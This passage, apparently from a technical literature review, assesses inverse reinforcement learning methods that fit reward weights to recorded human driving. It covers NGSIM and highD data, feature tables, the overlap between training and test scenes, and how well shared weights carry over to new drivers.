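Other causes are still missing from their model. It includes only the agents and road markings within 30 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about two seconds, whereas a human driver can see a queue forming much further ahead. The team also left out pedestrians and cyclists. If a recorded driver braked for a pedestrian, the model's input shows a car slowing down for no visible reason, and the learned reward has to attribute the braking to something else. More recordings with the same omissions would increase confidence in the wrong explanation without correcting it.

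Measurement error has a similar effect. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) chose highD over NGSIM, an older American data set, partly because NGSIM's fixed cameras produced less certain positions. Computing speed from position amplifies the errors, and computing acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) amplifies them further. Researchers therefore smooth the trajectories first, which removes some of the driver's real movements along with the noise. A comfort weight inferred from the smoothed data therefore partly reflects the choice of filter.

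### Reward weights fitted to real drivers

Researchers have fitted feature weights to human driving for years without successor features. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard learned individual drivers' styles this way in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015). Their method repeatedly computes the single best trajectory for the current weights, then adjusts the weights to bring that trajectory's features closer to those of the driver's trajectory.

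Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered a single best trajectory too strong an assumption, because people often drive less than optimally and may have several good options. Their method generates about 30 candidate trajectories of five seconds each, by combining target speeds up to 5 m/s above or below the current one with staying in lane or moving left or right. It simulates each candidate among the surrounding traffic, adds up its features, and assumes that the driver chooses by the Boltzmann rule:

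P(trajectory) ∝ exp(total featuresᵀw)

The totals do the job of Ψ, over a fixed five seconds and without discounting. The difference is that a simulator computes them for each scene, whereas a successor-feature method learns to predict them. Huang and colleagues wrote eight features:

| Aspect | Features |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Speed |
| Comfort | Size of the forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and forward jerk |
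| Risk | e to the power of minus the time gap, in front and behind, and whether a collision occurs |
| Effect on others | Total braking that the manoeuvre forces on other vehicles |

The algorithm learned seven of the weights, but Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 because fixing it gave better accuracy than learning it.

The data came from NGSIM, which recorded nearly 3,000 vehicles on 640 m of a Los Angeles motorway during a morning rush hour. Each vehicle was in view for about 50 to 70 seconds, which implies an average speed of 33 to 46 km/h, so any preferences the method found describe driving in dense traffic. Huang and colleagues assumed that a driver's preferences stay constant over this stretch, which is reasonable for one minute on a simple road.

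They fitted one model to each driver and a general model to all drivers together. They measured accuracy as the distance between the driver's real position after five seconds and the closest endpoint of the three most probable trajectories. The personal models were significantly more accurate than the general one, and both did better than standard formulas for following and changing lanes. Accuracy fell only slightly on scenes outside the training data. Predicting how other vehicles would respond to each candidate trajectory was also critical.

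This is some of the most direct evidence that weights differ between real drivers, but the test was easier than it looks because the training and test scenes overlap. Huang and colleagues cut each vehicle's recording into 50 five-second scenes, trained on 35 of them at random and tested on the other 15. Fifty such scenes fit into about a minute only if a new one begins roughly every second, so more than 90% of the test scenes share about four of their five seconds with a training scene. A personal model could therefore do well by learning the traffic of that particular minute. Showing that it had learned something lasting about the driver would require recordings of the same person on another day, which NGSIM does not provide.

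Other studies have given up individual detail for more data or harder scenes. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used 134 merges from a slip road in NGSIM, 80 for training and 54 for testing. With about one merge per driver, such data can describe how people generally merge but hardly how individuals differ. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) also sampled trajectories and tested its method on real driving with and without interaction between vehicles. Researchers still choose features by experiment. *Driving Behavior Modeling Based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tried various combinations of features, including new ones, in a linear reward for following and changing lanes on motorways.

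In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) trained a scoring model on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. Their car generates a varied set of trajectories, removes unsafe ones with a separate filter, and follows the one with the highest score. It drove autonomously in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip and handled cars that cut in or braked abruptly. This shows that a reward learned from people can guide a real car. But the model learned one score from all the experts, so it has no preference vector for an individual driver. It also relies on a person-designed filter for safety.

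*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) provides a stricter test of whether weights carry over to new people, though its vehicles travel in pairs and are not cars. The method treats the candidate closest to what a driver did over the next three seconds as that driver's choice, and fits the weights to these choices. The test left out one pair of drivers at a time, fitted the weights to the others, and scored them on the pair left out. On a scale where 1 is the top candidate and 0.5 is chance, the driver's choice ranked at 0.898 on average, and between 0.848 and 0.934 for individual pairs.

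The likelihoods show where this accuracy comes from:

| Weights | Mean log-likelihood | Typical probability of the driver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | −4.774 | 0.8% |
| All weights equal | −3.786 | 2.3% |
| Fitted to other pairs | −3.360 | 3.5% |
| Fitted to all pairs | −3.346 | 3.5% |

About 70% of the improvement over chance appears before any fitting, when all the weights are equal, so it comes from the features and candidates that people designed. Fitting the weights adds the rest, and including the tested pair in the data makes almost no difference. Shared weights therefore seem to carry over well to new people in this setting. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, because the study did not fit separate weights to each person, and people may differ more on a motorway than when travelling side by side.

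The fitted weights were not good enough to run the vehicles. A model that ranks candidates at a single moment misses effects that build up over a whole run, such as a pair that keeps swapping sides or spins on the spot. The planner therefore uses several weights that differ from the fitted ones. Successor features are meant to capture such effects, but this advantage is still untested on recorded human driving. highD would be a natural first dataset for that test. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* already puts trained models of human drivers in control of the surrounding cars in highway-env. Filos and colleagues tested ITD in the same simulator, but on scripted cars.
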